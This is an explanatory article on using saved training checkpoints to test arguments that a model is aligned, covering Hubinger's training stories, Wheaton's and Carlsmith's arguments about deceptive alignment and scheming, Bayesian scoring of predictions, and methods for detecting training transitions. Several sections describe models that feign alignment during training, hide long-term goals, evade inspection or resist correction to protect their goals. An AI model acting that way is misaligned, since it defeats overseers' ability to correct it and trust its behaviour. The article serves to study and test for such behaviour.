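# Testing Training-Based Alignment Arguments Against Intermediate Checkpoints

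## Alignment arguments that rest on how a model was trained

An AI system is aligned when it does what its developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody thought to test. To support a claim that a system is aligned, people may cite its behaviour in tests, findings about its internal workings, or its training. In an argument from training, people reason that the data and objective should have produced a model that works in a certain way, and that a model that works in that way is safe. This reasoning depends on how the model learned. Developers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can use them to check whether learning went as the argument requires.

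A training-based argument can stand by itself or form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

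### Stages of training and checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical structure that passes data through connections between artificial neurons. Each connection has a strength that starts out random, and these strengths make up most of the model's parameters. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm, typically a form of stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) puts the number of these adjustments in the trillions. Nobody specifies in advance what internal structure they should produce.

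Later stages start from the pretrained network. In fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of examples they have chosen, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the updates make highly graded attempts more likely.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at one point during any of these stages. Because the parameters determine how the network responds to an input, a researcher can use a checkpoint to test the model as it was at that point and examine its internals, even long after that stage of training. Comparing successive checkpoints shows what changed between them, but not which training examples caused the change.

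### What good behaviour leaves open

Programmers can read ordinary software line by line, but with a trained network they can read only its parameters, which *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes as inscrutable. Developers also test the network on specific cases, but the results are limited evidence of how it behaves in cases they didn't test.

Adding more cases is of limited help because two networks can give the same answer to every test question through different internal processes. For example, a model that answers every test question correctly may determine what is true and output that, or it may predict what the grader believes and output that instead. Tests can't distinguish these processes when the graders are right, because the answers differ only when the graders are mistaken. People would most like help with the questions that graders get wrong.

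Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger regards a more troubling version of this, deceptive alignment, as the biggest problem in the field. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it has some understanding of the training process and is playing along with it. Hubinger points out in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) that such a model might misbehave only in situations that testers find very hard to simulate.

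If researchers could read a model's internal processes directly, they could settle whether it is aligned without appealing to its training. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that they cannot yet do this well enough to catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. In his account, this leaves only vague theoretical arguments about what training might encourage, and people disagree sharply about how convincing these are. Hubinger's idea of a training story is an attempt to make such arguments specific enough to assess.

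### The parts of a training story

Hubinger described training stories in a 2021 essay, *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* A training story is an account of how training will go and what kind of model it will produce, with enough detail about the model's internal workings to indicate how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs. It consists of a training goal and a training rationale. The goal describes the mechanism the final model should have and explains why it would be safe. The rationale explains why this training should produce that mechanism.

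His example is a network that learns to tell pictures of cats from other pictures. The training goal starts with a specification, which describes the mechanism the network should use. Here, the network should recognise cats by the kinds of visual rules of thumb that people use. The second part is desirability, the reason for wanting such a model. Human-like visual rules are enough for the task, and they don't amount to an agent that might take extreme actions to carry out its own plans. The desirability argument has to cover every model that fits the specification, so a loose specification makes it hard to defend.

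The training rationale also has two parts, constraints and nudges. Constraints are conditions that any model produced by this training must meet, and the story has to show that the desired mechanism is compatible with them. For example, the cat classifier must fit its labelled pictures, and its mechanism must be one that the chosen type of network can implement. Many mechanisms would meet both conditions. An agent that values classifying cats as an end in itself, for instance, would label the training pictures just as accurately. Hubinger therefore also asks for nudges, which are reasons to expect the desired mechanism rather than the other candidates. A typical nudge is the argument that human-like rules are the simplest way to fit the pictures and that training favours simple solutions.

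One of the cat story's claims apparently turned out to be false. Researchers now have evidence that image-classifying networks depart from human visual rules of thumb. A classifier that relies on cues humans don't use may still be harmless, but the original reason for calling it harmless no longer applies. Hubinger wants people to ask of every story whether a slightly wrong assumption would lead to a small departure from the training goal or to a catastrophe.

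The same structure is harder to fill in when the stakes are higher. One proposal that Hubinger examined would train a model purely to predict a large and varied body of data, then study its internals to find out what it has learned about the world. The training goal is a predictor that uses concepts people can understand and does no internal optimisation, meaning that it doesn't search for ways to bring about some outcome. The proposal again relies on a bias toward simplicity to produce such a model. But the data describe many people pursuing goals, and a network that learns to predict goal-seeking behaviour may well develop goal-seeking machinery of its own. The choice of data and objective doesn't rule this out, so the proposal adds inspection during training to let developers stop the run if such machinery appears.

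Hubinger judges a training story on whether every model that meets its goal would be good for the world, and whether the training would produce a model that meets it. He also asks whether the plan is affordable and whether the resulting model would be useful enough to compete. Checkpoints provide evidence about whether training produces the intended model. They cannot make up for a badly chosen goal, because training that goes exactly to plan would then produce an undesirable model.

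### A rationale with no feedback

Many training rationales rely on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The appeal to simplicity is one example. Hubinger considers the approach promising but sees a serious weakness in it. Someone who relies on inductive bias alone must get everything right before training begins, because the argument provides no way to check during training that the model is learning the intended mechanism. The run ends with a well-behaved model whether or not the reasoning is correct, so the model's good behavior doesn't reveal a mistake.

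Hubinger rejected some readers' interpretation of training stories as an invitation to trust black boxes because of precedent. He considered rationales based on interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, among the most exciting because they supply feedback during training and might let developers see problems as they arise. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, he argued that developers who cannot observe how a model's internal structure responds to training must "get that structure right on the first try", and he doubted that humanity gets much right that way.

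Checkpoints are the obvious source of that feedback. Developers can use them for what Hubinger calls precursor checking, which means looking for something that must be present before the bad behaviour can occur and that is easier to detect. His example is how far ahead a model plans, because a model that plans only a short way ahead may be unable to deceive its trainers to gain something later. The check is only as reliable as the claim that the precursor is necessary. Hubinger notes that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself and so act much like one with a long horizon.

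Hubinger uses the term training process transparency for understanding what happens during training, including when and why particular features of a model emerge. A modest version explains many of the main developments in a run, and this was the kind of progress he could point to in 2022. An alignment argument needs more, because it has to establish whether a dangerous goal exists anywhere in the network and what in the training put it there. The hardest case is a model that actively evades inspection. Hubinger considers this case extremely difficult but suspects that watching training may be the only real chance of handling it, since sufficiently good tools could detect the planning for evasion while it was still forming. He acknowledges a circularity, because tools that work only on honest models cannot be used to check whether a model is honest.

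### Looking inside a checkpoint

Researchers can examine a saved model through its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when processing an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from those activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

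A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable concept. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) followed features through pretraining and found that most begin to form around a specific point, with more complex ones emerging later. A circuit is a group of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Some circuits in language models complete repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the circuit raises the probability of "B". Kendiukhov (2025) surveys methods including probing and circuit analysis in a review of developmental interpretability, the study of a network's structure through how it forms during training.

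### Saphra's case for watching training

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to finished models. Naomi Saphra, a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute when Quanta Magazine interviewed her in 2025, has argued for years that this is a mistake. She named the habit in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), and she takes evolutionary biology as her model for a better approach. Biologists explain many traits by their history, and some traits, like the human tailbone, have lost the function they once had. Saphra thinks trained networks contain such leftovers too. For example, individual neurons in image classifiers often respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats, but performance improved when researchers intervened during training to prevent such neurons from developing.

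Experiments on a finished model do not always reveal that a feature is left over from earlier in training. In language models that learn by filling in blanked-out words, some attention heads (components that control how much each word draws on the others) specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Saphra recounts in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that one team observed these heads in 2019 and another found that removing them damaged performance more than removing other heads did. This looks like good evidence that the model relies on them, but Saphra suggests that they might have mattered early in training and then fallen out of use. Removing them could still do damage if the rest of the network had grown entangled with them.

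Saphra sorts evidence into observation of a trait, correlation across many models, and deliberate intervention, each of which can apply to finished models or models in training. A comparison of 25 finished models found no significant correlation between how strongly the grammatical heads specialised and the models' grammatical ability. The pattern was clearer during training, when the heads specialised abruptly and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. This is the order one would expect if the ability depends on the heads, but Saphra cautions that observation alone cannot establish causal claims, which require interventions. She also grants that some simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history.

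Saphra proposes that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints, which adds little work where the checkpoints exist. Some research models, such as those in the Pythia and MultiBERTs collections, have public checkpoints, but companies rarely release them for proprietary models. Outsiders also almost never get to compare more than one training run of a large model. Comparing runs matters because, as she told Quanta Magazine, small events early in training can push a model in a direction from which it never recovers.

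Saphra describes in The Gradient how she encountered this problem in her own research. Her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed, which sets a run's random starting conditions. The finished models fell into distinct clusters, and a model's cluster predicted how well it would handle unfamiliar inputs. A classifier in the worse cluster may have become trapped early in training in a basin, a region of low loss that further small adjustments do not lead out of. Or it may have been slow, and training stopped while it was still in a stage that the better models had already passed. The finished classifier would be the same in both cases, but more training would help only the slow one, so the team examined several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which fits the idea of a trap. Some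 of the others moved to the better cluster, so the trap could not explain every run.

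## Turning a training claim into predictions that can fail

Saphra's coauthors could learn from their checkpoints because a trapped classifier and a slow one should have changed differently as training continued. Most training rationales, however, describe only what the data and objective will eventually produce, so researchers have to work out what that implies about the model partway through training and which observation would show the rationale to be wrong.

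Arguments about deceptive alignment are good candidates for this approach because several of them depend on the order in which a model acquires a few properties.

### The order argument

David Wheaton, writing as DavidW, made one such argument in *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023). In the scenario he examined, a model first learns a proxy goal, which usually leads to the same behaviour as the goal its developers intend. Hubinger gives an example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right rather than to get the coin. In the deceptive version, a more capable model later realises that training could change its goal, and then behaves as its developers want until they stop watching.

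Wheaton lists four properties a model needs for this. It must pursue goals in the outside world. It must care about results beyond the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores together. It must understand the intended goal, or it couldn't imitate a model that has that goal. And it needs situational awareness, which means it knows it is a model in training and that its actions affect how training changes it.

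Suppose the model understands the intended goal before it has any strong goal of its own, and fine-tuning then presents examples on which a proxy would score worse than the intended goal. The easiest way for the updates to improve the model's choices on these examples is to connect those choices to the concept it already has, since a separate proxy would add nothing. If a proxy goal comes first, the model may already be pursuing it when it learns what its developers want. Even then, the examples can correct the goal as long as the model lacks either long-term goals or situational awareness, because it has no reason to hide the proxy goal. The dangerous case is a model that has a proxy goal, long-term goals and situational awareness before it understands the intended goal, or at about the same time.

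In a follow-up, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argued that the usual training methods produce a safe order. Pretraining on text supplies concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, and fine-tuning only has to point the model at them. He expected pretraining to produce neither long-term goals nor situational awareness, since each helps a model deceive only if the model also has the other. If the benefit of deception behaves like the product of the two, then while one is near zero, a small increase in the other has almost no benefit for training updates to reinforce. But a model could still acquire situational awareness for some other reason. Hubinger suggests that it could help a model answer questions about machine learning more effectively.

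### Kinds of prediction

Wheaton's central claim is that a model understands the intended goal before its behaviour becomes goal-directed. To test this, researchers need to measure both properties at the same checkpoints. The claim fails if the measure of goal-directedness reaches its threshold first. The checkpoints must also be closer together than the two events, because researchers can't tell which came first if both properties appear between one checkpoint and the next. A harder problem is that the two measures may differ in sensitivity. A probe can detect faint traces of a concept, whereas a behavioural test for goals works only on a model capable enough to pursue one. Understanding would then seem to come first even if the two developed together.

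A claim about timing concerns when a single property appears in training, measured by the number of training steps or relative to a boundary such as the one between pretraining and fine-tuning. Wheaton's view that situational awareness doesn't arise in pretraining is one example, and clear signs of awareness in the last pretraining checkpoint would refute it. But researchers first have to decide what counts as awareness. Hubinger points out that language models learn a great deal about training processes from machine learning papers. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) separates such general knowledge from self-locating knowledge, which is the model's recognition that the facts apply to itself. A quiz about gradient descent would measure only the general knowledge.

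Wheaton also claims that examples which separate the intended goal from its proxies will redirect the model's goal. A series of checkpoints may show the goal changing while the model trains on those examples, but the goal might have changed without them. To find out, researchers can continue training twice from the same checkpoint, once with the examples and once with ordinary ones in their place. If the goal changes in the same way both times, the examples weren't needed.

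Other claims are about persistence. A model that pursues the intended goal halfway through training is reassuring only if it continues to. One commenter on Wheaton's post suggested that a model might quickly learn a decent version of the intended goal, then lose it as its knowledge of the world improves. Eventually the model could reason its way to good training behaviour from many long-term goals, and small pressures in training could push it towards one of those instead. Another commenter replied that goals tend to become entrenched, because the model earns its rewards by pursuing its current goal and the resulting updates strengthen that goal. To test either view, researchers have to repeat the same measurement at every later stage, and the claim has to specify how long the goal should last. A goal that survives fine-tuning may still change if developers continue to train the model after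 deployment.

A claim that something is absent is easier to refute than to confirm. Wheaton holds that pretrained models have no long-term goals. One convincing detection would refute this claim, but failing to find such goals supports it only to the extent that the test would have found them if they existed. Researchers can estimate this by deliberately building a model with long-term goals and checking whether the test detects them, although planted goals may be easier to find than goals that form by themselves.

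### What a rival story predicts

Hubinger's talk makes a detailed rival argument. He considers a model that perfects its proxies before it learns about the training process. Such a model would already be doing what its developers want, so deception would not improve its score and its goal would be stable. He thinks this order is unlikely for any complicated goal, because each refinement of a proxy helps less than the one before, and early in training a model gains most of its performance by learning how the world works. The model will probably find out what goal the training is meant to instill while its proxies are still crude. After that, the updates may replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's knowledge of the intended goal, or the model may end up with a goal of its own and use that knowledge to look aligned.

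Wheaton and Hubinger both expect the model to learn about the intended goal fairly early, but they disagree about what drives its behavior at that point. In Wheaton's account it has no strong goals yet, while in Hubinger's it already acts on a collection of proxies. A probe that finds the concept of the intended goal in an early checkpoint therefore doesn't favor one account over the other.

One commenter made a related objection to Wheaton: a model can represent a goal perfectly in the part that predicts the world without representing it in the part that approves plans. Asked separately how complete the model's understanding has to be, Wheaton replied that completeness matters less than whether the model's goal *is* its best understanding of the intended goal. If it is, the model can't pretend to be aligned, because as far as it can tell it already is. Deception requires separate representations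 of what the developers want and what the model wants. Researchers would therefore need to establish which representation drives the model's choices, which is harder than finding a representation of the intended goal.

Neither author wrote out predictions for particular checkpoints. The table derives them from the two arguments and assumes that situational awareness appears during fine-tuning.

| Checkpoints | Wheaton's story: understanding comes before goals | Rival story: proxies come before understanding |
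|---|---|---|
| Early: end of pretraining and first steps of fine-tuning | The model has a rough concept of the intended goal. It shows no consistent goal across tasks. | The model may have the same concept, but proxies already guide its choices. |
| Middle: fine-tuning, before situational awareness | As goals form, they draw on the concept of the intended goal. Corrections carry over to new kinds of cases. | Corrections fix the cases in training, but the proxy still decides new ones. The model begins to give up reward now for gains in later episodes. |
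| Late: after situational awareness | The model behaves the same whether or not it expects correction. Its goal and its concept of the intended goal are one representation. | The model behaves well wherever it expects correction. Its own goal is separate from its concept of the intended goal. |

Late checkpoints are the least useful for behavioural tests, because under both stories the model behaves well when observed. In Carlsmith's example, a model has learned to pursue gold coins over all time, although its developers wanted it to collect them only within the episode. At an earlier checkpoint, before the model has situational awareness, the developers can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more later. It will accept, and training can penalise that choice. Carlsmith warns that a situationally aware model might refuse the same offer to protect its goal.

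He also gives reasons this opportunity may be smaller than it looks. Developers may not think of all the long-term goals that could fit the training data. They may not know when situational awareness begins, in which case they can't tell which checkpoints belong in the middle row. A model may already be close to situational awareness when pretraining ends. A long-term goal can also form after the model becomes aware, for instance when a model with competing impulses reflects on its goals. Finding no long-term goal in the middle checkpoints would not rule this out.

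The order in which a model develops might also not matter. Carlsmith considers this in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of his report. Training might first produce a schemer, a model with long-term plans for power, and then turn it into one that pursues only reward in the current episode, because a model that skips the extra scheming is faster. Or it might turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer, because a schemer can have a simpler goal. In either case the final model depends on what training favours in the long run, and the early checkpoints reveal little about it. Hubinger found evidence on both sides. Copies of one language model that researchers fine-tuned on identical data sometimes handled new tasks very differently, which suggests that the path matters. But some networks trained on arithmetic perform poorly for a long time and then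 learn exactly the right algorithm, whatever happened before. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards the view that the path doesn't matter much. Anyone who argues from order to alignment therefore has to show both that the model developed in the predicted order and that a different order would have led to a different model.

### How much a match is worth

When a checkpoint prediction comes true, the support it gives the story depends on how likely the same result was under the rival. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

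odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the story is true ÷ probability of the result if the rival is true)

In an invented example, someone considers the story and its rival equally likely before looking. Understanding comes before goals in 90% of training runs if the story is true and in 30% if the rival is true. If a run shows that order, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so confidence in the story rises from 50% to 75%. The opposite order has probabilities of 10% and 70%, so if the run shows that instead, the odds fall to 1:7 and confidence drops to 12.5%.

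If the rival claim instead predicts the same order in 80% of runs, a match raises confidence only to 53%, because the result was nearly as likely under either claim. Finding the concept of the intended goal in an early checkpoint gives roughly this little support for Wheaton over Hubinger.

Measurement error also weakens a test. Suppose the instrument reports the wrong order 20% of the time. The original 90% chance of seeing the predicted order if the story is true then falls to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the 30% chance if the rival is true rises to 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). A reported match now raises confidence in the story to about 66%, and a reported mismatch lowers it only to about 30%. Repeating the test on more runs helps if the errors are random, but not if the instrument always detects concepts sooner than goals, because it would then report the predicted order in every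 run whichever story is true.

The effect of a mismatch also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. Wheaton put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%. Carlsmith gave about 25% for scheming in a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human-level model trained with standard methods. These estimates are for somewhat different outcomes, but they show how far apart informed people can begin. With a perfect instrument and the original probabilities, a mismatch would lower one person's confidence in the story from 99% to 93% and another's from 75% to 30%.

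The calculation compares only two stories, and both could be wrong. Another commenter on Wheaton's post raised a third. Human raters have biases and sometimes reward a model for saying something false. A model could learn about those biases in pretraining and then, once it becomes goal-directed, aim for whatever gets high ratings. Wheaton accepts that such models are a danger but leaves them outside his argument. Yet this model would also understand its training before it acquired goals, so it would pass his order test. Suppose all three stories start at one third and the ratings story, like Wheaton's, predicts the order in 90% of runs. A match then raises each of those two to 43%, so evidence against deceptive alignment can support another kind of misalignment as much as it supports alignment.

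### Settling the test before the run

All of these calculations assume that researchers decided what would count as a match before they saw the results. For the order argument, a threshold chosen afterward could support either conclusion. In another invented example, a probe reads the intended goal from a model's activations with 80% accuracy at checkpoint 20 and 95% accuracy at checkpoint 60, and the model first passes a test for consistent goals at checkpoint 40. Understanding came first if 80% accuracy is enough to count as understanding, but the goals came first if the threshold is 95%. Wheaton says the model's understanding needn't be especially complete, and the commenter who asked him how much is enough suspected that the whole disagreement lay near that question.

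"Goal-directed" is just as flexible. Wheaton describes a spectrum from models with no coherent goals, through models about as coherent as people, to models that single-mindedly maximise something. He sees virtually no chance of deceptive alignment below human-level coherence and is quite uncertain about what happens around that level. If a model showed consistent goals before it understood the intended one, a defender of his argument could say, perhaps correctly, that those goals were too weak to count. But if the defender raises the threshold only after seeing the result, the original prediction has failed, and the revised one needs a new run to test it.

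People who expect deception can also explain away evidence against their view. If checkpoints show no long-term goal before situational awareness, they can say that the goal formed later, and Carlsmith's report describes how it might. If late checkpoints show no such goal either, they can say that the model may be hiding it. Scheming in general is compatible with almost any series of checkpoints, so anyone testing for it has to specify which version they mean, including when the goal should form and which instrument should detect it.

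Choosing an analysis after seeing the results weakens the evidence, as the earlier numbers can illustrate. Suppose researchers try five combinations of probe and threshold and report whichever one shows the predicted order. If the rival is true, each combination has a 30% chance of showing that order. Assuming for simplicity that the five are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the story is true, at least one is practically certain to succeed. A reported match then raises confidence to only 55%, compared with 75% for a single analysis chosen in advance. The same arithmetic applies to a developer who repeats a training run up to five times until one passes.

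Developers should also commit in advance to how they will respond if a prediction fails. They could withdraw the training argument from the safety case, stop the run, or return to an earlier checkpoint and change the data. By the time a bad result arrives, they will have paid for the run and will have a strong incentive to blame the instrument. The instrument is sometimes at fault, so the plan should specify which checks would show this, such as a trial on a small model in which the order is already known.

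Settling on a test that both sides will accept is harder. Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* argued that standard training would probably lead to an AI takeover. In an appendix, she agreed that it would be extremely valuable to know what would count as major evidence against her view, but she found such an experiment difficult to describe because the models of the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play along with their training. In the comments on the essay, she suggested training a model to pursue red things and then rewarding it for pursuing blue ones. If it kept pursuing red things, that would show that early motives can survive later training that works against them. She didn't expect sceptics to find this test reasonable, and Wheaton's posts suggest that she was right. He gives little weight to demonstrations in which researchers deliberately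 create a misaligned goal, because he thinks they don't show whether a large model would acquire one by accident.

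## Finding transitions in loss and behaviour curves

To test a prediction about the order or timing of events in a training run, researchers have to establish when those events happened. The easiest way is to plot the model's loss, or its score on some task, against the amount of training and look for a transition, a comparatively fast qualitative change. These curves can show when the model's output changed, but not which mechanism changed it.

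### Total loss

Training software normally records the average loss at every step, so the loss curve has no gaps. Researchers examine its slope because a transition that affects many predictions makes the loss fall faster for a while, leaving a visible bump.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports such a bump in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The study covered 34 transformers, ranging from tiny models to one with 13 billion parameters. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but in models with more than one layer it briefly fell faster at just one point, early in training.

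Most transitions are too small to see this way. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that matters for one in 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its loss on those tokens drops by 2. Its average loss drops by only 0.0002. Many such drops at different times add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth curve is no evidence that a model developed gradually. An alignment argument may well concern behaviour this rare in the training text.

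### A score for one capability

A narrower score can reveal what the average hides. Olsson and colleagues wanted to measure in-context learning, which they define as a model's ability to predict later text better by using what came earlier in the same passage. Their score is

in-context learning score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50

Both losses depend on the model's general knowledge of language, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared effect. The difference is negative when extra context helps, but people usually report its absolute value.

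The gain from context was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) before about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, this rise takes up perhaps 1–2% of training, and the bump in total loss occurs during it.

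Induction heads, the attention heads that complete repeated patterns, formed in the same window. The team found them by giving each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The circuit needs heads in two successive layers, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form induction heads, and its in-context learning never improved much.

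The coincidence suggests that induction heads cause the improvement, but Olsson and colleagues note that the models may instead have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Their experiment with an altered architecture, discussed later with other changed training runs, is a more direct test.

The score also misses some differences between models. It settles at about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although the large model predicts better at every position. Most of the large model's advantage comes in the first ten tokens, and the subtraction cancels that out. A constant score also doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so the model may need new mechanisms to maintain the same gap. Anyone who argues that a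 mechanism persists would need to examine it directly.

### What falls between checkpoints

If induction heads cause the improvement, they should form slightly before the score changes or along with it. Researchers can check this only at saved checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of language models with 154 checkpoints each, far more than other public collections offered at the time. They saved each model at the start of training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the checkpoints at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 fall at 2.10, 4.19 and 6.29 billion tokens, and only the second is inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion.

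With one checkpoint inside the window, at 4.19 billion tokens, researchers can tell which event came first only if one has finished by then and the other hasn't started. If two events are half a billion tokens apart, the chance that a checkpoint falls between them is about one in four. Researchers may get a hint of the order from partial values at the middle checkpoint, but they then have to decide how much attention makes an induction head and how much improvement counts as in-context learning.

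Other checkpoint schedules cover training very differently. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, started with a checkpoint every 100 steps and steadily widened the gap to 25,000 steps. The counts below follow from the published schedules.

| Models | When checkpoints were saved | Checkpoints between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
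| Olsson and colleagues, small models | Every 50 steps | About 50 |
| Olsson and colleagues, full-scale models up to 16 layers | Each time the number of steps doubled | 1 |
| Biderman and colleagues | Doubling up to step 512, then every 1,000 steps | 1 |
| Chang and colleagues | Gaps widening from 100 to 25,000 steps | About 27 |

The evidence that everything changed at once is therefore much weaker for the full-scale models, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. Their small models have good coverage, but the transition in those models, at about 1–3 billion tokens, overlapped with a scheduled rise in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. That rise lasted until 1.5 billion tokens. The team doesn't believe a scheduled change caused the transition, but the rising learning rate could have affected its timing.

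Researchers also cannot assume that a transition will occur in the same training window in another model. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time until an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length would roughly quadruple that time.

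Doubling the spacing between checkpoints also leaves long gaps late in training. In the larger Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, accuracy on some tasks began to depend on how often relevant terms appeared in the training data. A doubling schedule would save nothing between steps 65,536 and 131,072. Researchers may also skip checkpoints that exist. For example, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 Pythia checkpoints, with none between steps 10,000 and 30,000, a gap of about 42 billion tokens.

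Because Pythia's code and data order are public, researchers could in principle fill some of the gaps between its checkpoints by resuming training at step 1,000 on the same data and saving more often. Outsiders can't do this with a proprietary model, so its developer has to choose a checkpoint spacing that suits the prediction being tested.

### Curves for individual tokens

A finer method tracks the loss on one token in one passage across every checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues did this with the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the transition, their model became much better at completing the repeated name "Dursley". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would be expected to make this mistake, so the two curves give more information about the mechanism than the average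 loss does.

Chang and colleagues collected loss curves for a million tokens outside the training data. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting parameters and data order. For each token, they recorded when the model learned it and how much the loss rose again afterwards. They counted a token as learned when its loss first got halfway from chance to its lowest value. Total loss fell smoothly, but the loss on many individual tokens dropped and rose suddenly.

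These rises and drops often recurred in all five runs. A typical token's curve was closer to its own curve from another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves. This agreement helps test a training rationale, because an event that appears in only one run may be due to the random seed. However, the five runs shared one architecture and one dataset, so they don't show which of these was responsible for the agreement.

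Even a single token's loss curve doesn't show which skill caused a change. Predicting one word may require grammar, a fact and a repeated pattern, each learned at a different time, and two unrelated skills may improve at the same moment.

### Grouping examples and grouping checkpoints

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that aims to separate these skills. Training moves the parameters in many directions at once, and POLCA relies on the idea that different skills may depend on different directions.

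The method first looks for directions in which the total loss curves most steeply, adding new ones as it works through the checkpoints. It then estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. For example x and direction b, between checkpoints t and t + 1, the main part of the estimate is

(slope of x's loss along b at t) × (distance the parameters moved along b)

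plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes gives each example a separate loss curve for every direction. POLCA discards directions in which the average loss doesn't fall, then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes. The output is a set of clusters, and researchers have to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as hundreds or thousands, but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster. POLCA groups the digits separately for each direction, so it has more chances to find one very pure cluster. But one of the top two directions alone produced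 a cluster with 90% carries, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The claim that these clusters reveal sudden breakthroughs is less secure. The team dates a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and calls it hidden if it comes after the total loss has levelled off. By this measure, 35.5% of POLCA clusters had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss. But even a smooth curve has a point where its slope changes most, so the count doesn't show how sudden the changes were.

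POLCA also needs very frequent checkpoints. The addition experiment measured losses every 20 steps, and the largest model in the study had 40 million parameters. Finding the directions takes a lot of compute, and the team expects that work on large models may have to use less frequent checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find, which would make the clusters harder to detect. A developer could use the method to discover skills that nobody thought to measure, but would then need a new training run to test any prediction based on them.

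Hidden Markov models group checkpoints instead of examples. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) fits one to several measurements of the network's parameters, taken at each checkpoint in runs with different seeds. The model assumes that a run moves between a few unseen states, each with its own typical measurements, and assigns every checkpoint to one of them. A change of state marks a possible transition, and researchers can compare the sequences of states in different runs. The model uses these measurements because fitting it directly to the parameters would require far too much data, so it misses any change that they don't capture. It also divides a run into separate states even if development was continuous, so a boundary between states needs support from another measurement.

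### Whether the metric creates the jump

A sudden rise on a curve may also come from the way researchers score the model. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", where performance on a task jumps once models reach a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and mostly disappeared when the same results were plotted with continuous measures (recounted in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*).

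The same argument applies to checkpoints. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, and the model seems to have learned almost nothing. When p rises by another 0.2, to 0.9, the score jumps to 35%.

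Schaeffer and his coauthors allowed that some jumps might be real, and the jump in the in-context learning score is a good candidate. The score is the difference between two average losses and involves no pass/fail threshold, yet more than half of its final gain appears in a small part of training. Chang and colleagues also found sudden changes in a continuous measure for individual tokens.

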